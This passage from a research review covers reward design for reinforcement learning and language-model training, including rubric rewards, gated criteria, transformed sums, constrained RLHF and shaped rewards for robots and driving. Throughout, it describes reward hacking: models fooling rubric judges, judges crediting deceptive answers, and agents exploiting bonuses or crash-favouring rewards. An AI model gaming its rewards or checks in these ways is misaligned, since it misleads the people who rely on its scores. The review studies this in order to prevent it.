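The two studies disagree about what goes wrong. *Rubric Dropout* attributes the problem to a fixed set of criteria and a judge that the model can fool, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding the criteria up. Yang and colleagues compared two judges on the same test criteria, whereas the ProRubric team used the same judge to compare two sets of criteria. Each team's experiment was therefore suited to revealing the fault it describes.

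The ProRubric results also suggest that the training judge was weak. On 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training on the sum, this share rose to about 45%. The researchers changed the judge used for testing but never trained with a stronger one, so they did not rule out the weak judge as an explanation.

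Grouping the rewards also changed how the judge assessed the criteria. It read each group and decided whether everything in it held, rather than giving separate verdicts for the program to multiply. This may have made its verdicts stricter or harder to fool. A gap in the original rubric also affected the results. Adding one heavily weighted criterion, which asked whether the answer was direct, relevant and suited to the user, raised appropriateness under the sum from 26.0 to 34.2. That is almost as much as grouping the original criteria achieved, though the new criterion closely resembled the test.

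Training several models on the same medical rubrics and testing them all on the physicians' criteria could separate the explanations:

- **A stronger training judge with the ordinary sum.** If appropriateness no longer fell, the weak judge would be the main cause. If it still fell, the sum or the missing criteria would be more likely.
- **Separate verdicts from the original judge, multiplied by the program within each group.** A gain here would come from the way the verdicts are combined, because the judge's task would stay the same.
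- **The ordinary sum with random dropout.** A large gain would support the fixed-target explanation, since dropout leaves the average reward for each criterion in the same proportion.

More than one explanation may be right, so it would also be useful to test these changes together. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only the method of weighting and combining them when evaluating answers. It found no consistent improvement and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. But as with Pan and colleagues' correlations, a result for existing answers may not hold for the new ones that training produces, so any test of these changes should include training.

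### Making one reward depend on another

A designer who knows which criteria are essential can withhold the reward from answers that fail them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional. Its program calculates the usual weighted sum but replaces it with zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Meeting additional criteria therefore raises an answer's score only if the answer passes this check.

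They trained a model on three datasets to answer questions about images. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, it scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than a model trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The two training setups differed in their criteria, judging and method of combining scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful, because one false failure on an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. Yu and colleagues' trained judge assessed individual criteria with 95.0% accuracy, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. They limit such errors by having a program check facts such as numbers and times where possible. Without this check, the judge wrongly credited 21.2% of deliberately deceptive answers, compared with 18.0% with it.

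An easy reward is less able to make up for a harder one if the model gets it only after earning the harder one. Liu and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model a reward for staying within the length limit only when its answer was correct. With their own training method, this raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%. It also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, though that share had been 85.6% before training. With ordinary GRPO, the same change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Changing the weight on the length reward also had a more predictable effect once that reward depended on correctness.

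Some checklists need more than one gate. For example, an explanation of how to take a drug has little value if the answer recommends the wrong drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) represents such dependencies as a graph and adjusts each criterion's score according to the criteria it depends on. This requires a person or another model to identify the dependencies correctly.

### Transforming scores before adding them

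A less abrupt alternative is to make high scores on one term worth progressively less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, do this for reward models trained on human comparisons. Such a model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

probability of preferring the new answer = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

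Here r_ref is the score of a reference answer that is good enough. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of this probability for each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and add the results:

u = Σ log σ(r_i − r_ref,i)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good enough in every respect. It is a softer version of requiring every criterion to hold, much like the products that some robot designers use to combine rewards and penalties.

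In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good enough on each of two properties. Another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both answers, so the second answer's strength on one property fully makes up for its weakness on the other. After the transformation, the comparison is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 against 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45, so the balanced answer leads by a factor of 1.8. Even perfect performance on the stronger property could not raise the unbalanced answer above 0.45.

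The transformation also reduces the incentive to exploit small errors in a reward model. With raw scores and a particular drift penalty strength, raising an answer's chance of being preferred from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as likely after training, relative to the original model. With transformed scores, the same increase makes it only about 1% more likely.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. According to a separate evaluator model, training with the transformed sum improved both properties more often than training with the best of nine weighted sums. The advantage appeared while the model had changed little, before reward hacking became severe, which suggests that it came partly from preventing a high score on one property from making up for a low score on the other. When they trained for one property at a time, the transformation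 also reduced habits such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to consult a professional.

Choosing the reference answers still requires judgement. If r_ref is too low, the model gains little reward from improving after an early success. If it is too high, the transformed score behaves almost like the raw one. In tests on helpfulness, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid function helped on its own.

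*MatrixReward* (2026) instead compares each answer's full set of scores with the best and worst scores in its group. An answer gets a higher reward for being close to the best scores and far from the worst. The method averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.8 for a weighted average of the same scores.

### Setting targets for each reward

A designer can set a target for each term instead of maximising it. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) note that each reward model is useful only up to a point, after which higher scores go with worse human ratings. They found that these points shift when the reward models' scores are correlated, so studying each model separately can give the wrong targets.

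*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method. It keeps the language model close to its original behaviour while requiring the reward to reach its target. For several rewards, training seeks a balance in

J₀ + Σ μ_i (J_i − θ_i)

where J₀ measures closeness to the original model, J_i is the average score from reward model i, and θ_i is its target. The multiplier μ_i acts as a weight that changes during training. It rises while J_i is below the target and falls when J_i is above it. Once the model has reached its target for politeness, for example, becoming even more polite cannot make up for a shortfall in accuracy.

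But the targets apply to averages, so a model could still meet its accuracy target by making up for bad answers to hard questions with perfect answers to easy ones. Finding the targets also requires human ratings or a more trusted model. Moskovitz and colleagues developed a way to search for the targets during a single training run, and they report better evaluation results with the constraints than without them.

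### Normalising each reward separately

A term's scale can also change its influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can have unequal effects even when the judge ranks answers correctly on each. If a judge scores success at 0.9 and failure at 0.1 on one criterion, but at 0.6 and 0.4 on another, meeting the first adds four times as much to the sum as meeting the second.

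GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is why a formatting reward of 0.01 counted as much as one of 0.1 in the earlier example. This division can also remove the difference between meeting one criterion and meeting several. If the model samples two answers and one earns nothing, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one criterion or two, with each worth a reward of 1.

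GDPO, by Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. Meeting both criteria now gives an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71. A final rescaling across all the prompts in the batch keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. If only one of 16 answers meets a criterion, its advantage on that criterion is almost four times as large as when eight answers meet it. Rare successes on a difficult criterion therefore have more influence than under a plain sum, as do rare mistakes by the judge.

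Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached similar accuracy, 29.3%, but never learned the format. In the maths experiment with a length limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy fell from 29.8% to 29.4% with GDPO and to 23.1% with GRPO.

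GDPO normalises each reward separately but still adds the results, so it does not make any criterion essential. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that each earn exactly one of two rewards, two answers earning the first and one the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would distinguish them, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they also cancel to zero. In their maths experiments, the model still optimised the length reward first under GDPO, until they made that reward depend on a correct answer.

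## How shaping terms are chosen and tested

Most designers choose shaping terms and their weights by trial and error. They write a weighted sum, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, change a term or a weight, and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports the same for all eight research teams that described their process. Trial and error catches obvious failures, such as a car that drives in circles for a bonus, but it is less likely to reveal that a reward works only with the algorithm used for tuning, or only in the situations the designer watched.

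### A grid with food and water

Booth and colleagues studied both problems in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The task reward is 1 for each step without hunger, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

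In one study, researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the total task reward collected during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the functions again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. One function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained on it spent about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

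Most designers would not have chosen many of these rewards, so Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts. Agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Each score averaged only ten runs, and noise in those averages pushes the agreement figures towards zero, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

The 30 experts had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone, but 97% of the experts added shaping. The correct policy was optimal under 25 of the 30 final rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

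The main cause was that experts judged how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, for about 0.3 per step, even though the order of the states looks sensible. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that goes there can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which gains roughly 7 compared with staying at the water. It then loses roughly 12 by walking back hungry and thirsty.

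Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 experts had rejected a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice when tested with at least one of three standard algorithms. They counted a reward as clearly better if it averaged at least four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode, so some of these differences may be modest. Others were very large. One expert rejected a reward that produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with a DQN variant, and submitted one that produced 1,031. These tests did not use the experts' own algorithms and settings, so they show that the choices transferred badly, but the choices may still have been right for the original setup.

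### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of them in detail. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used shaping terms, including eight of the ten. None of those eight described its shaping terms separately from its task reward. Knox and colleagues also propose eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

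| What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a guarantee or good argument that it is safe | A penalty for changing lanes, which discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| A ranking of behaviours that people would reject | A crash earns more than staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Driving earns more than staying parked even with frequent crashes |
| A loophole that agents learn to use | Circling to collect rewards for progress |
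| A missing outcome | No term for passenger comfort |
| An outcome counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| A task reward tuned to help the agent learn | All eight teams that described their process |
| An incomplete description of the problem | Nine of the ten papers |

The second check requires only arithmetic. For example, the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of added speed. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for being fully in the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues compared three cases, assuming a route of one kilometre, a top speed of 60 kilometres per hour and no discounting.

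| Behaviour | Return | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the route | 1,003 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes halfway | 501 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Seven of the nine reward functions testable this way gave a higher return for the crash than for staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes cause no real injuries.

In the CARLA example, an extra crash penalty of more than 501 would correct the ranking, but it would not make the car safe. With a penalty of 1,000, a car that crashes on one trip in ten still has an average return of about 853, so driving still beats staying parked. The third check therefore calculates how often a car can crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. Setting that limit at one crash in 10,000 trips would require a penalty of about 10 million. The two rewards that passed the second check did badly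 on this one, because driving still scored higher than staying parked with a crash every 1.02 kilometres under one reward and every 0.11 kilometres under the other.

Such a penalty might teach an untrained car never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest putting the full penalty in the task reward but training with a small weight on it at first, then raising the weight as the car improves. By the end of training, the car learns from the task reward with the full penalty.

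### Measuring agreement with a person

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking check into a score, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and a program checks which behaviour in each pair has the higher return. Without ties, the score is

(P − Q)/(P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. The three driving cases form three pairs, and only the crash and the parked car are in the wrong order, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The score counts every disagreement equally, including this dangerous one, so a designer should also look at the individual pairs. In endless tasks, potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if both behaviours in each pair have the same starting conditions.

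Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With the score, they picked the reward that trained better agents 93% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw only the reward functions. But Muslimani and colleagues ranked the behaviours with the same task measure that they used to judge the agents, so a real expert's rankings might have been less helpful.

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Everyone saw the returns for 15 pairs of landings that an expert had compared, and six people also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on these six people's rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the size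 of the benefit is very uncertain. People in both groups still changed the weights more than 40 times on average.

It is also unclear how many comparisons are needed. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 recorded behaviours closely matched scores from 1,200. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the score predicted which trained agents a vision-language model would prefer, but it took about 100 comparisons for the predictions to be comfortably better than chance. The score also covers only the recorded behaviours, which is why a positive correlation failed to rule out reward hacking in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

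### A reward that suits a limited agent

The ranking check assumes that a good reward ranks behaviours as the designer does. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), and later Sorg, argued that the best reward for training a limited agent may not do this. They separate the designer's measure of success, M, from the reward r on which the agent trains. In the notation of Booth and colleagues, who built on this work, the optimal reward is

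r* = argmax_r E[M(τ)]

where τ is a run by an agent trained on r. An agent that always finds the best policy needs nothing beyond the task reward. An agent with limited foresight, memory or training time may score higher on M with a different reward.

For example, suppose the robot in the six-cell corridor looks only one move ahead. With the task reward alone, left and right look equally good until it reaches cell 4, so it chooses between them with equal probability and takes 21 moves on average to reach the goal. With a bonus of 0.5 for each move to the right, it takes five moves. But with the same bonus, a robot that plans far ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 would never reach the goal, because it would pace next to it forever to keep collecting the bonus.

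A limited agent does not always need extra terms. Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best reward for Hungry Thirsty penalised hunger less when the agent was not thirsty, which encouraged it to drink. But in Booth and colleagues' version, the best reward for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 gave 0.5 for each step without hunger and −0.05 for each step with hunger, regardless of thirst. This is the task reward scaled and shifted by constants, which doesn't change the ranking of policies when every episode has 200 steps. For PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method, the task reward itself was the best of the 107 rewards.

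Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two rewards: a task reward that states the problem, and a training reward that is treated as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can judge the task reward by how it ranks behaviours, and the training reward by how much task reward the resulting agents earn. This is compatible with Knox and colleagues, who object to tuning the task reward but accept tuning a separate shaping reward. However, the designer has to test the training reward again after changing the algorithm, because a more capable agent may exploit terms that helped a weaker one.

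### Rewards written by language models

Language models can automate much of the trial and error. In Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code for simulated robots. The system trained agents on many candidates in parallel, kept the better ones and had GPT-4 improve them. Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. But the search could test hundreds of candidates, while the experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried an average of four in an hour.

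Wang and colleagues examined what goes wrong with such rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They found two common faults and a rarer one:

- **Reward flooding.** Frequent small rewards outweigh the task reward. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.
- **Misunderstanding the environment.** The code confuses the numbers that stand for actions, for example, or reads information that the program does not provide.
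- **Weak shaping.** The added rewards are too small to guide the agent.

The method trains an agent for 500 episodes and checks for signs of these faults. An average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests flooding. If the success rate and the average reward are both below 0.1, the shaping may be too weak. The language model then receives the results and a warning, and revises its code. It can do this up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table shows final success rates in four grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

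| Task | Task reward only | One attempt by the model | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped greatly in DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door before it can reach the goal. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents with no shaping did best on average.

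The gains from revision do not come mainly from the warnings. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numerical results, without naming any faults, success fell to 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. A fixed list of common faults, with no diagnosis of the current reward, brought it back to 87.6% and 70.7%. They then gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment before their first attempt. Revision changed average success by −5.6 to +15.7 points across the six combinations of model and task, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also tried a simple search. The model wrote two candidate reward functions, the program selected between them by their task results, and the model then wrote two revisions without any warnings. Training on the best of these functions worked about as well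 as diagnosis with the same number of model calls and training episodes.

The warnings could also do harm. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and reported reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced this test with one based on the trend in returns, which stopped the false alarms but brought no reliable improvement.

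They also trained five agents on each of five generated rewards for DoorKey. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. Repeated training on one generated reward therefore gives little evidence of how reliably the language model writes good rewards.

A language model may also choose poor subgoals. Hounwanou and colleagues asked one to plan 20 grid-world tasks and compared its plans with human-written subgoals. Judged by a simple test of shared words, the plans covered 54.8% of the human subgoals and included an average of 5.3 others. Some of these may have been harmless rewordings, but a designer who rewarded every planned subgoal would have added many unchecked terms.

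### Learning the weights from comparisons

A program can also learn the weights from comparisons between behaviours. The usual method treats the difference between two returns as a prediction of which behaviour the person prefers, then adjusts the weights to make the person's choices more probable. Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 study instead maximises a smooth version of the alignment score, which they call Soft-TAC. It is the average over all pairs of

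tanh(α(G_preferred − G_other))

where G is a behaviour's return and α sets how sharply the score responds to differences.

The methods differ most when the current weights strongly contradict a preference. If the preferred behaviour has a return 5 lower than the other, the gradient with respect to the return difference has a magnitude of 0.99 in the usual method and 0.0002 in the new method with α at 1. Mistaken comparisons, and preferences that the available terms cannot explain, therefore have much less influence. But a correct comparison may also have almost no influence if the initial weights strongly contradict it.

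Muslimani and colleagues learned the reward weight on progress in Gran Turismo from 1,429 pairs of drives, treating the drive with the shorter lap time in each pair as the preferred one. The default weight of 1.0 gave an average lap time of 276.0 seconds. The usual method chose a weight of 0.5, which gave 277.7 seconds, and the new method chose 7.0, which gave 270.7 seconds. They tuned only this weight, so the result does not show that the new method can set many weights at once.

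Lunar Lander was a harder test, with eight weights and 148 human comparisons. Agents reached the landing pad in 70% of attempts with the new method and 50% with the usual method, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained with the game's own reward, which uses the same eight terms, always reached the pad. The learned weights did about as well as weights chosen by people who had seen the alignment score, but were far from the best available. Learning weights also cannot add a term that is missing from the reward.

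### A procedure for testing a shaped reward

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Write down the task reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode before adding any shaping. Do not change the task reward to make learning easier.
2. Before training, calculate the shaped return of a success, a failure halfway, doing nothing and repeating each bonus. If the ranking is wrong, change the weights or use potential-based terms, which also made a humanoid robot less sensitive to its weights. For a language model, edit some answers and see how the reward changes.
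3. During training, log the total from each term separately, along with the task reward and episode length. If one term keeps rising while the task reward stays flat, examine that term first.
4. Compare versions by task reward alone, over several training runs. Include a version without shaping, and give it as much training as the shaped versions received in total, including trial runs.
5. Test the chosen reward in situations that played no part in the tuning, and train for longer than in the trial runs. Repeat the comparison after any change of algorithm or discount factor.
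6. Watch some episodes, especially those with the highest shaped returns. The task reward may itself be a proxy, in which case a high score can hide a failure.
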